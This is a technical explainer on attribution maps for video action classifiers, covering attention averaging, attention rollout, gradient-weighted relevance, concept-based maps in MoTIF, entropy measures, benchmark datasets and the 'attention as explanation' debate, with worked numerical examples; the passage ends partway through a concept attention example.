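# Attribution maps for video models: how they locate evidence in time and space, and when they mislead

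## What a map over video frames claims to show

An attribution map for a video model assigns weights to the frames of a clip, to regions within those frames, or to named concepts such as "paddle", to show what a prediction was based on. Most of these models are video classifiers, networks that score a clip for every action on a fixed list and predict the action with the highest score. Researchers first made such maps for still images, where they show only where the evidence is. Because video adds time, people usually read a video map as showing when the evidence occurs as well as where. The practical motive, according to *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026), is that people who put a classifier into a household robot or use it to assess surgical skill need to know why it gave an answer, and a good test score does not reveal this.

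In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) ran MoTIF, a classifier they built around named concepts, on a clip from *Pirates of the Caribbean* in which a character eats an apple and then throws it away. MoTIF predicted "eat", but the dataset's label is "throw". Anyone investigating that result will want to know which frames it came from (the bite or the throw), which part of the picture, and whether a nameable concept accounts for it. They also have to specify which class they are asking about. A frame with the apple in the man's hand may raise the scores for "eat" and "throw" by the same amount, in which case it helps explain why "eat" scored highly but not why it beat "throw". Explaining why "eat" won requires a contrast class, which is the class the prediction is compared with, in this case "throw".

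A classifier can also rely mainly on spatial evidence or mainly on temporal evidence. Vasu and colleagues use the example of a robot that recognises "put-down plate". The classifier might recognise the plate by its appearance and infer the action from context, in which case it will fail when a hand covers the plate. Or it might recognise the downward movement and infer the object, in which case it will fail when the user lowers something that isn't a plate. A single heat-map over the video is bright wherever either kind of evidence matters, so the reader can't tell which kind the classifier used.

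### From video to tokens and windows

A map can be no finer than the model's input, which is much coarser than the video. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) describes TimeSformer, a video model built on attention without convolutions. By default, TimeSformer takes 8 frames, one from every 32 in the video, each 224 pixels square. It cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches per frame and 1,568 for the clip. A learned linear transformation turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds another vector that encodes the patch's place and time. The result is a token, the unit on which a transformer operates. An extra classification token, which corresponds to no patch, serves as the readout, meaning that the classifier takes its summary of the clip from this token's final state.

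At 30 frames per second, those 8 frames are about a second apart. A hand can release an apple in less time than that, and if the release falls between two sampled frames, no map can assign weight to it, because the model never received the frames that show it.

Other models divide time into windows, short runs of consecutive frames that count as one time step. MoTIF uses 16 frames per window by default, 8 for the short clips of one dataset and 32 for the long recordings of another. When its front end is an ordinary image model, MoTIF picks one frame at random to represent each window. A high weight on a window may therefore reflect only one frame in sixteen, and the map does not show which. MoTIF compares each window with a list of concept phrases and records a similarity score for each phrase. The scores for one phrase over time form a concept channel.

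### Why the weights always go somewhere

Many of these maps start from attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information in a transformer. Each token yields a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard, the weight that a query gives to token *j* is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

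where *d* is the length of the key vectors. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With keys from other time steps this is temporal attention; with keys from the same frame, spatial attention.

The fraction is the softmax function. Its denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the weights always add up to one and measure only how well each frame matches the query relative to the others. If a query matches all 8 frames badly, with a score of −5 for each, every frame gets a weight of 1/8. The weights are the same if it matches them all very well, with a score of +5 for each. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so they cannot show that none of the frames match.

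When a trained language model has nothing to fetch, a few fixed tokens, typically the first ones, often receive most of the attention weight whatever the content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, links this to the sum-to-one rule. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved the link for one artificial task, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero at every other position. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must, with high probability, give nearly all its weight to the first token at every non-trigger position. An attention layer without the sum-to-one rule can do the same task with no weight there. The theorem is about a synthetic sequence and does not directly cover video, and for deeper models it guarantees the effect only in some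 layer, at some position. Still, it shows that a network can give a token a weight close to 1 as a way of doing nothing.

Rescaling a map for display can make it more misleading. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024), a method for drawing maps from attention, rescales the values in each frame so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes the map easier to view, but it gives the strongest region full colour even where it barely exceeds its neighbours.

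### Three readings of one picture

Suppose a map of the apple clip peaks early, at the bite. A reader might conclude that the network moved information from that moment into its later computation (the routing claim), that the prediction depended on that moment (the dependence claim), or that the action happened then (the event claim).

The routing claim is about what happens inside the network. For an attention map, it is true almost by definition at the layer that supplied the weights, but it is weak because a heavily weighted token can contribute nothing. In Ran-Milo's task, for example, the first token receives nearly all the weight but contributes a vector of zeros. Knab and colleagues say that a peak in temporal attention shows which context their model, MoTIF, used to update a concept channel, but they advise against treating the peak alone as decisive visual evidence.

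The dependence claim is about what the model would have predicted if the frames had been different, for example whether it would still predict "eat" if the frames with the bite were altered. This claim can mean more than one thing. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, showed that a single video can contain several separate sets of frames, each of which preserves the prediction when the rest are masked. The prediction may then survive the loss of any one set, so a set can be sufficient without being necessary. Frames can also matter only in combination. For a clip labelled "Bending something until it breaks", two frames sufficed, one with an intact match and one with a broken match. A map with one weight per frame has to divide the credit between them, and it isn't obvious that there is a right way to do so.

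The event claim is about the world, so annotators can settle it by watching the clip, without any information about the model.

People judge a map by three standards that follow from these distinctions. Faithfulness is how well the map agrees with what the model used, so it corresponds to dependence and, more loosely, to routing. Researchers test it by changing the input or the model. Temporal localisation is how well the map's temporal profile agrees with the labelled start and end of an action, so it corresponds to the event claim. A temporal profile has one weight per frame or window, which comes from summing or averaging the map over space or concepts. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a person would point to.

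Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility for models of text, and their reasons also apply to video. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human-provided labels can't test faithfulness either, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better with the highlights than without, even though the highlights would be false as an account of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will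 be wrong on some inputs.

For the apple clip, the standards can conflict. A map that peaks at the bite localises the labelled action, "throw", badly. But if the bite drove the prediction, that map is faithful, and one that peaked at the throw would be less faithful. The map alone can't establish whether the bite drove the prediction.

There are four main sources of maps, and they don't all speak to the same claim:

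- Attention maps reuse the weights that a transformer computes anyway; Wang and Liu, for instance, average those of the last layer to get one number per frame.
- Concept maps track how strongly each window matches a named concept and, in MoTIF, multiply that score by the concept's weight for the class.
- Gradient maps measure how sensitive a class score is to small changes in the network's internal activations. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, made such maps for tennis clips; one highlighted the moving rackets and another the court, missing the players.
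- Removal maps come from blurring regions or replacing frames and checking whether the prediction survives.

Attention maps come closest to showing routing, and removal tests come closest to showing dependence. Gradients also measure dependence, but only for very small changes. A raw concept score indicates that something resembling "apple" is on screen, which is closer to a claim about the world than about the prediction. The score relates to the prediction only once the class weight is applied.

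### Measuring how even a map is

Some maps have one clear peak and others are nearly flat, and it is useful to have a number for the difference. Knab and colleagues use entropy. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that are non-negative and add up to one,

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \ln w_t$$

Entropy, *H*, is 0 when one time step has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *T*, when all the weights are equal. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, *H* / ln *T*, which runs from 0 to 1. The exponential of *H* is the effective number of frames, which is how many equally weighted frames would have the same entropy.

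Suppose a map covers 8 frames, with a weight of 0.65 on one and 0.05 on each of the other seven. The large weight contributes 0.28 to the entropy and the small ones 1.05 together, so *H* = 1.33. Dividing by ln 8, which is 2.08, gives a normalised value of 0.64, and the effective number of frames is 3.8. With equal weights, the normalised value would be 1 and the effective number 8. The normalised value is as high as 0.64, even with nearly two-thirds of the weight on one frame, because the small weights add up. Both measures also depend on clip length. If the peak stays at 0.65 and the remainder is spread evenly over 63 other windows, the normalised value falls to 0.50 while the effective number rises to 8.1. Anyone who compares clips of different lengths should probably look at both.

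Entropy doesn't depend on position. Moving the 0.65 from the second frame to the seventh leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to tell whether a peak is in the right place. Low entropy also isn't a sign of quality. MoTIF has a temperature setting that controls how sharply it pools its per-window scores into one prediction. When Knab and colleagues varied it, the entropy of the temporal weights changed systematically while accuracy barely changed, so a sharp temporal profile can result from the setting.

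### The datasets

The evidence on these maps comes from a small group of public datasets.

| Dataset | Material | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 (SSv2) | Short clips of hands and everyday objects | 174 classes, such as pushing something from left to right |
| Kinetics-400 | About 240,000 clips of human actions | 400 classes, such as playing tennis |
| UCF101 | Short clips of sport and daily activities | 101 classes |
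| HMDB51 | Short clips, including film scenes | 51 classes |
| Breakfast | Long recordings of people preparing food | 10 activities, each with several stages |
| COIN | Instructional videos | The task, with the start and end of each step |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Kitchen work from the wearer's viewpoint | A verb and a noun for each action |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Cooking from the wearer's viewpoint | Actions, with a record of the wearer's gaze |
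| THUMOS14 | Long, untrimmed videos, mainly of sport | The start and end of each action |

A dataset's labels limit what a study can test. Testing temporal localisation requires start and end times, which COIN and THUMOS14 provide but HMDB51, with one label per clip, does not. EGTEA Gaze+ records gaze, so a study can use it to test a map's plausibility by comparing the map with human attention.

The datasets also differ in how much time matters. Bertasius and colleagues trained a TimeSformer with spatial attention only, so it could not relate one frame to another. On Kinetics-400 it reached 76.9% accuracy, against 78.0% for the version with temporal attention added. On SSv2 it reached 36.6%, against 59.5% with temporal attention. The larger gap on SSv2 makes sense given its classes. As Saha and colleagues note, picking an object up and placing it down can consist of the same frames in opposite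 order.

A model may not use temporal reasoning even on a dataset that rewards it. Knab and colleagues shuffled the windows of test videos and reran one version of MoTIF. On UCF101, accuracy went from 94.7% to about 94.5%, as one might expect. On SSv2 it fell only from 30.0% to about 27%, which they take to mean that appearance supports many of the model's predictions even there. But shuffling tests whether a model uses order, and a model that ignores order can still depend heavily on one window.

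## How temporal and spatial attention are turned into a map

A transformer already computes its attention weights, so making an attention map takes almost no extra computation. But there are far too many weights to display. If a model compares every patch in an 8-frame clip with every other patch, one attention head in one layer produces about 2.5 million weights. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. To get one number and one picture per frame, someone has to choose a layer, decide which queries to use and average over the rest, and these choices partly determine what the map shows.

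### Joint and divided attention

Bertasius and colleagues compared two main ways for TimeSformer to relate patches across a clip. In joint space-time attention, the model compares each patch's query with the keys of all 1,568 patches and the classification token. The resulting 1,569 weights sum to one across the whole clip, and a frame's share is the sum of the weights on its 196 patches.

Divided attention has two steps in each block. In the temporal step, the model compares a patch only with the patches at the same place in all 8 frames and with the classification token, which gives 9 weights. It updates the patch's token with the result, then uses separately learned matrices to compute new queries, keys and values from the updated token. In the spatial step, it compares the patch with the 196 patches of its own frame and with the classification token. The two steps take 206 comparisons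 per patch, instead of the 1,569 needed to compare it with the classification token and every patch in all 8 frames.

The choice between joint and divided attention hardly affects accuracy. The joint version reached 77.4% on Kinetics-400 and 58.5% on SSv2, both within about a point of the divided version. The choice matters more for a map, because the joint version gives a patch one weight that covers both time and place. The divided version has separate temporal weights for each of the 196 places and separate spatial weights for each frame, so a temporal profile can be taken directly from the temporal weights.

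However, that profile covers only one position in the frame, so no single set of temporal weights follows a moving object. If an apple moves from the upper left to the lower right, temporal attention at the upper left compares the apple with whatever appears there later. The apple's new position can affect the upper-left token only through a spatial step or a later block.

### Averaging the last layer: STAA

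STAA, the method of Wang and Liu, takes the simplest route. It runs the clip through the model once and extracts the attention weights of the final layer. If $\alpha^{(a)}_{p,t}$ is the weight that head *a* puts on patch *p* of frame *t*, and there are *A* heads and *N* patches per frame, the frame score and the spatial map are

$$M_t = \frac{1}{AN}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\alpha^{(a)}_{p,t} \qquad\qquad M_{p,t} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\alpha^{(a)}_{p,t}$$

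Wang and Liu's notation doesn't specify which tokens' queries these weights come from. This matters in a joint model because the classifier uses only the classification token, so in the last layer only that token's weights can affect the prediction. The model never uses the patches' outputs from that layer, so a map that also averaged over their queries would mostly show weights that had no effect. It is also unclear which matrix STAA uses. Wang and Liu write their formula for joint attention, but the 78.0% accuracy they report for their TimeSformer on Kinetics-400 is that of the divided version, which has no joint matrix.

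When Wang and Liu laid the raw weights over the video, the heat-map flickered from frame to frame and often spread across the whole picture. They therefore set every weight below its frame's mean plus one standard deviation to zero, then rescaled each frame for display. The rescaling removes differences between frames, so only the frame scores show whether one frame received more attention than another.

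The maps were evaluated against two general-purpose methods, SHAP and LIME, on 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos, 30 from each class. SHAP scores each of 8 segments by its average effect on the prediction across combinations of the other segments. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for randomly masked copies of a frame.

| Method | Faithfulness score | Monotonicity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
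| SHAP | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw weights | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA with threshold | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

STAA's speed advantage over SHAP and LIME is credible because it needs only one pass through the network, while they need many. In a streaming test, its explanations took roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds.

The quality scores are much harder to interpret because the formula for faithfulness contradicts its description. Wang and Liu mask 70% of the regions that a map marks as most important, and define faithfulness as one minus the average change in the normalised prediction. By that formula, a score near 1 means that masking changed the prediction very little, but they describe it as meaning a large change. If they used the formula as written, the thresholded map's 0.844 corresponds to a change of only 0.156 and the raw map's 0.190 to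 a change of 0.81, which would make the raw map the best of the four and the thresholded map the worst. The published numbers don't show whether the formula or the description is wrong.

Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the share of the video masked, from 10% to 90%, and the fall in the probability of the class. Hiding more of a video usually does more damage in any order, so I expect even a random ranking to score above zero, but the comparison doesn't include one. The thresholded map also can't determine the full masking order. At most half of a set of unequal numbers can lie a full standard deviation above their mean, so any mask that covers more than half of the patches has to include some that the map scores as zero, and the map doesn't rank those. The LIME row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Wang and Liu ran LIME on a separate image model that processes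 one frame at a time.

### Attention rollout

A more basic weakness of using only the last layer is that, by then, a token that started as a patch of frame 5 has absorbed information from other frames, so a high weight on it need not mean that frame 5 mattered. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input.

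Rollout has to allow for residual connections. A transformer layer doesn't replace a token with what attention brings in; it adds the new information to the old token. Abnar and Zuidema represent the old token by the identity matrix *I*, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1. They average the heads of layer *l* into one matrix, $W_l$, mix it half and half with the identity so that the rows still add up to one, and multiply the results across the layers:

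$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I \qquad\qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Each entry of *R* is a sum over all paths from an input token to an output token, with the weights along each path multiplied together.

Take a model with two layers, a classification token and one token for each of three frames. Rows are queries and columns are sources, in the order classification token, frame 1, frame 2, frame 3. Suppose the first layer's weights are

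$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{so that}\quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.55 & 0.05\\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the classification token's row matters. Let it be (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so a last-layer map peaks sharply at frame 2. Mixing in the identity turns that row into (0.5, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05). The rollout weight of frame 1 is then

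$$0.5(0.1) + 0.05(0.9) + 0.4(0.4) + 0.05(0.05) = 0.2575$$

The same sum gives 0.275 for frame 2 and 0.1175 for frame 3, and the remaining 0.35 stays with the classification token, which corresponds to no frame. After rescaling to sum to 1, the three frames have 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18. Frame 1 has risen from 0.1 to nearly the same value as frame 2 because the second layer attended to a frame 2 token that already contained much of frame 1.

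The result depends heavily on the half-and-half mix of attention and identity matrices. Without the identity matrix, the weights are 0.73, 0.10 and 0.17, and the peak moves to frame 1. The factor of 0.5 is an assumption, since the true proportion depends on the size of the added vector relative to the old one, which rollout doesn't measure. Divided attention has two matrices per block. One way to handle them is to treat the temporal and spatial steps as two layers, each with its own identity matrix.

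Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow to each input. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better on the verb task, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is about six trillion for the 1,569 tokens of a TimeSformer clip. This is probably why the video papers use rollout.

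More recent papers are careful about what they take rollout to show. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the network's internal states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of still images, keeps rollout because it closely reflects how the transformer routes information, but notes that it does not depend on which class scored highest. Rollout is therefore best read as evidence of how information is routed, and even there Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the approximation rests on many simplifying assumptions.

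### Making the map depend on the class

Rollout produces the same map of a clip for every class, so its map of the apple clip can't show which evidence supports "eat" and which supports "throw".

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, modified rollout by weighting the attention with gradients. Each gradient measures how much the score of a chosen class would change if an attention weight rose slightly. They also compute each weight's relevance by starting with a value of 1 at the chosen class and passing it backwards through the network, with rules that keep the total constant. They multiply each weight's gradient by its relevance, set negative products to zero and average over heads. Then, as in rollout, they add the identity matrix and multiply across layers.

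Suppose, as a simplified example, that the attention weight stands in for the relevance, and that one head gives the frame with the bite a weight of 0.6 and the frame with the throw 0.3. For "eat", let the gradients be +2 at the bite and −1 at the throw. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1.2 and −0.3, and the negative product becomes zero, so the map shows only the bite. For "throw", let the gradients be +0.5 and +2. The products are now 0.3 and 0.6, so the map peaks at the throw, though the attention weights haven't changed.

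To explain why "eat" scored higher than "throw", one could instead use the gradient of the difference between the two scores. In the example, this gradient is +1.5 at the bite and −3 at the throw, and the resulting map keeps the bite at 0.9 and drops the throw. The subtraction has to come before the negative values are removed, because removing them first would discard the evidence against "eat".

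Chefer and colleagues evaluated their method on still images and text, so their results don't directly establish how well it works over time.

### What drops out on the way

An attention map keeps the weights but not the value vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.6 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds one of length 2. A raw map ranks these two tokens in the wrong order, and rollout has the same problem.

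After attention, each block passes every token through a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The MLP doesn't move information between frames, but it can amplify or cancel what attention has just brought in. Raw attention and rollout ignore the MLP. Gradient-weighting recovers part of what they leave out, because both the gradient and the relevance travel back through the value vectors and the MLP layers.

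Averaging over heads hides differences between them. If one head gives three frames weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and another gives them (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the average is (0.475, 0.05, 0.475). Two heads that each split their weight between the first and last frames would produce the same average. Averaging over patches can hide small objects. Suppose a hand covers 4 of the 196 patches, and temporal attention for those 4 puts 0.9 on frame 5. If the other 192 patches spread their weight evenly over 8 frames, frame 5 averages 0.14, ignoring the classification token, which is barely above the 0.125 of a uniform map. For an action that happens in a small part of the picture, I would look at temporal weights patch by patch before concluding that the model weighted all frames about equally.

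### How researchers have read the maps

Bertasius and colleagues drew rollout maps for TimeSformer on SSv2 clips. They concluded that the model had learned to attend to the relevant regions, such as the hand when it was visible and only the object when it wasn't. They didn't test whether altering those regions changed the prediction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *VidTr*, did much the same for a model that also separates temporal from spatial attention. They report that spatial attention focused on informative regions and grew stronger in deeper layers, while temporal attention skipped repetitive frames but found nothing meaningful in early layers. An older convolutional network labelled a clip of someone catching a fish as "sailing", and its activation map highlighted the water and the people sitting behind. VidTr labelled the clip correctly, and its map highlighted the action. The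 maps suggest a plausible explanation for both answers, but that explanation is based on visual inspection.

The paper's nearest thing to a test is a method for saving computation. Zhang and colleagues noticed that temporal attention concentrated on a few frames when a clip was informative and spread out evenly when it wasn't, so they built a smaller model that drops the time steps with the most nearly uniform attention. It reached 75.7% on Kinetics-400, compared with 74.9% when they averaged neighbouring steps, 75.4% when they merged them with a convolution, and 77.7% for the full model. Uneven attention therefore carries some information about which steps to keep, though the margin over convolution is small. But the method selects time steps by how they distribute their own attention, while a map usually shows how much attention a frame receives. They also trained the smaller model with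 those steps dropped, so it could adapt to their absence.

Minoura, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Action Spotting and Temporal Attention Analysis in Soccer Videos*, compared attention with labelled times. Their transformer receives one minute of football as 120 frames, half a second apart, and decides whether it contains a card, a substitution, a goal or none of these. For correctly recognised actions, they measured the average gap between the labelled moment and the frame with the most attention:

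| Action | Average position of the attention peak |
|---|---|
| Card | 1.39 seconds after the label |
| Substitution | 2.69 seconds before the label |
| Goal | 10.84 seconds after the label |

Minoura and colleagues explain the gaps between the attention peaks and the labels by what is on screen. The referee holds up the card at about the labelled time, an official raises the number board before a substitution, and celebrations and replays follow a goal. I find this convincing as a description of where the weights go. A replay may be the best evidence that someone scored, so the late peak for goals could be faithful, but they didn't cut the replays to see whether the model still recognised the goals. They also averaged signed differences, so peaks well before and well after the label can cancel out. They call the method rollout, but their formula adds up the attention that a frame receives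 in each layer and multiplies the totals. It has no identity matrix and no matrix product, so it can't trace information that moved from one frame to another between layers.

In *Everything is a Video*, Hudson, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the next frame of a sequence and averaged its temporal attention over layers. When the model coloured grey videos, the first frames received the most attention, and they suggest that this keeps the colours consistent. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise because each frame can draw only on itself and earlier frames. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this restriction alone pushes attention towards the start of a sequence. Replacing the first frame with a differently coloured one would help separate the two explanations.

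### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had already debated whether attention weights can be read as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights over words with gradients and with the effect of leaving each word out. Attention correlated only weakly with either measure, though the two agreed well with each other. They then changed the attention weights in trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They found such weights for many examples. They argued that if attention to quite different words gives the same answer, there is no particular reason to treat the original weights as the explanation.

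Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search chose weights for each sentence independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so the model might never be able to produce those weights. They instead trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. They argued that attention might be an explanation and that the earlier experiments hadn't ruled it out.

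The second design also has limits. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a model forced to copy every prediction, including mistakes, is likely to exploit the same patterns in the data and so end up with similar attention. Failing to find an alternative attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Finding one is also hard to interpret, because the second model may be using other valid evidence for the same answer.

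Later results suggest that much depends on whether the original model is kept. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that researchers could push attention far from the original either by starting from a trained model's parameters or by training a new model, but that starting from the trained model caused a large drop in accuracy. This fits a distinction that I think resolves part of the dispute. A second model that gives the same answers with different attention shows that the answers don't determine the attention, but the first model's attention may still describe the first model accurately. The task matters too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the search for alternative weights worked for text classification but not for question answering or inference between sentences.

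Not all of this carries over to video. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so moving attention weight from one to the next should barely change the answer, and alternative weights ought to be easy to find. These alternatives would also matter less, because both maps would point to the same event. The objection would be more serious if weight could move from the bite to the throw without changing the answer. Video transformers also have many attention layers, each bypassed by a residual connection, so changing the weights in one layer may have little effect even if attention as a whole matters.

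The warning about mixing does apply to video models. In the text models of *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, attention agreed better with the importance of the internal representations it was applied to than with the importance of the input words. A video transformer's deeper layers likewise attend to tokens that already combine several frames. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies. Shuffling temporal weights inside a trained video model may put it in a state it never reaches on real clips, so a changed prediction would be hard to interpret.

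## How concept scores show which evidence appeared when

Even an accurate attention map doesn't show what kind of evidence it marks. A concept bottleneck model does, because it first scores the video for a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Many such models give each concept one score for the whole video. In MoTIF, Knab and colleagues keep a separate score for each window, so readers can examine which concept supported a prediction and when.

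### From phrases to a prediction

To get concepts from training clips, Knab and colleagues give Qwen 3, a model that takes both images and text, a few frames from one window and the clip's class label, and ask it to list the objects and actions in that window. A text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and they discard near-duplicates, which they identify by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). With a cut-off of 0.9, 186 to 366 phrases remain for Breakfast and 1,748 to 2,325 for SSv2, depending mainly on the encoder and the amount of training data.

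MoTIF then processes a clip in five steps:

1. An encoder trained to match images with text turns each window into a vector. The cosine similarity between this vector and the vector for phrase *c* is the concept's score in that window.
2. Each concept channel attends over time, but only to itself. Three learned numbers per concept multiply the score to give a query, a key and a value, each a single number where an ordinary transformer has a vector. Attention then updates the channel in the usual way.
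3. The model rescales and shifts the updated score and applies the Softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), which is near 0 for very negative inputs and near *x* for large positive ones. The result is the concept's activation in window *t*, $Z_{t,c}$, which is always positive.
4. For each class *k*, the model multiplies the activations by learned class weights $W_{k,c}$, sums them and adds a constant $b_k$. This gives the window a score for the class.
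5. Log-sum-exp pooling combines the window scores into one score for the clip, and the class with the highest pooled score wins.

The last two steps are

$$\ell_{t,k}=\sum_c W_{k,c}\,Z_{t,c}+b_k\qquad\qquad \hat\ell_k=\tau\ln\sum_t \exp(\ell_{t,k}/\tau)$$

where τ is the temperature, 1 by default. Pooling works as a soft maximum, so a window that scores far above the others largely determines the result. Except on SSv2, Knab and colleagues don't allow negative class weights, so a concept can support a class but can't count against it.

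Because everything after step 3 is this simple, two quantities describe where a class score came from:

$$C^{(k)}_{t,c}=W_{k,c}\,Z_{t,c}\qquad\qquad \pi^{(k)}_t=\frac{\exp(\ell_{t,k}/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_{u,k}/\tau)}$$

$C$ is the amount that concept *c* adds to class *k* in window *t*. The window weights π form the temporal profile for that class. Each weight is also the exact derivative of the pooled score with respect to that window's score, so it measures dependence for very small changes.

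### Three windows and two concepts

Suppose the apple clip has three windows (a bite, a pause and a throw) and the vocabulary has only "apple" and "arm swing". In this invented example, the class "eat" has a weight of 1 on "apple" and 0.5 on "arm swing", the class "throw" has weights of 0.5 and 1, and the constant for each class is zero.

| | Bite | Pause | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of "apple" | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
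| Activation of "arm swing" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Score for "eat" | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Window weight π for "eat" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score for "throw" | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| Window weight π for "throw" | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

In the first window, "apple" contributes 3.0 to "eat" and "arm swing" contributes 0.1. Pooling gives 3.60 for "eat" and 3.16 for "throw", so the model predicts "eat". The same activations produce a temporal profile that peaks at the bite for "eat" and at the throw for "throw".

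To summarise the clip, MoTIF averages each concept's contributions, weighted by π. For "eat", the averages are 2.38 for "apple" and 0.29 for "arm swing"; for "throw", they are 0.67 and 1.55. With "throw" as the contrast class, "apple" favours the prediction "eat" by 1.71 and "arm swing" opposes it by 1.26.

The two contributions to "eat" add up to 2.67, but the pooled score is 3.60. The difference, 0.93, is the entropy of the window weights π. With τ = 1, the pooled score equals the weighted average of the window scores plus this entropy, so a class gains up to ln *T* from having *T* similar windows. The gain is minor in a short clip, but a Breakfast training video has about 65 windows on average. If each of them scores 1 for a class, the pooled score is 5.2, which is higher than that of a class with one window at 5 and the rest far below zero. A class with weak evidence throughout a long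 recording can therefore beat a class with one strong moment, and the concept contributions won't show why.

### Global concepts, local concepts and attention maps

MoTIF explains a prediction with three outputs. The global concepts are those with the largest π-weighted contributions to the predicted class. The local concepts are those with the largest contributions within one window. A concept attention map shows the weights from step 2 for one concept as a grid, with a row for each window being updated and a column for each window it draws on.

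The local lists add more for some videos than for others. Knab and colleagues compared the top four concepts of each window with the top four of the whole video. The average overlap was 67% on Breakfast, where an activity has several stages, and 92% on UCF101, where most windows have nearly the same list as the whole video. The local concepts on UCF101 therefore give little information about when anything happened, although their order can still change from window to window.

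Even where the lists do differ, a large contribution in a window doesn't prove that the evidence was on screen at that time. The activation comes after attention, so some of the 0.5 for "apple" in the throw window could have come from the bite. The concept attention map is there to show such transfers, and Knab and colleagues offer a guide to its patterns:

- A bright diagonal means that each window draws mainly on itself or its neighbours.
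- A vertical stripe means that many windows draw on the same one, which they call a temporal anchor. In a correctly classified sandwich clip, the map for "bagel" has strong stripes at a few characteristic windows.
- A diffuse or uniform map means, on their reading, that the concept is present throughout. The map for "paddle" in a kayaking clip is nearly uniform, with slight emphasis on two windows.

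With scalar queries and keys, however, some of these patterns are much easier to produce than others. The raw scores in a row are one query multiplied by each window's key, so a positive query ranks the windows by their keys and a negative query ranks them in reverse. Take a channel with the values 0.5, 2 and 1, and let the learned multipliers be 1. The concept attention map is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.23 & 0.48 & 0.29\\ 0.04 & 0.84 & 0.11\\ 0.14 & 0.63 & 0.23 \end{pmatrix}$$

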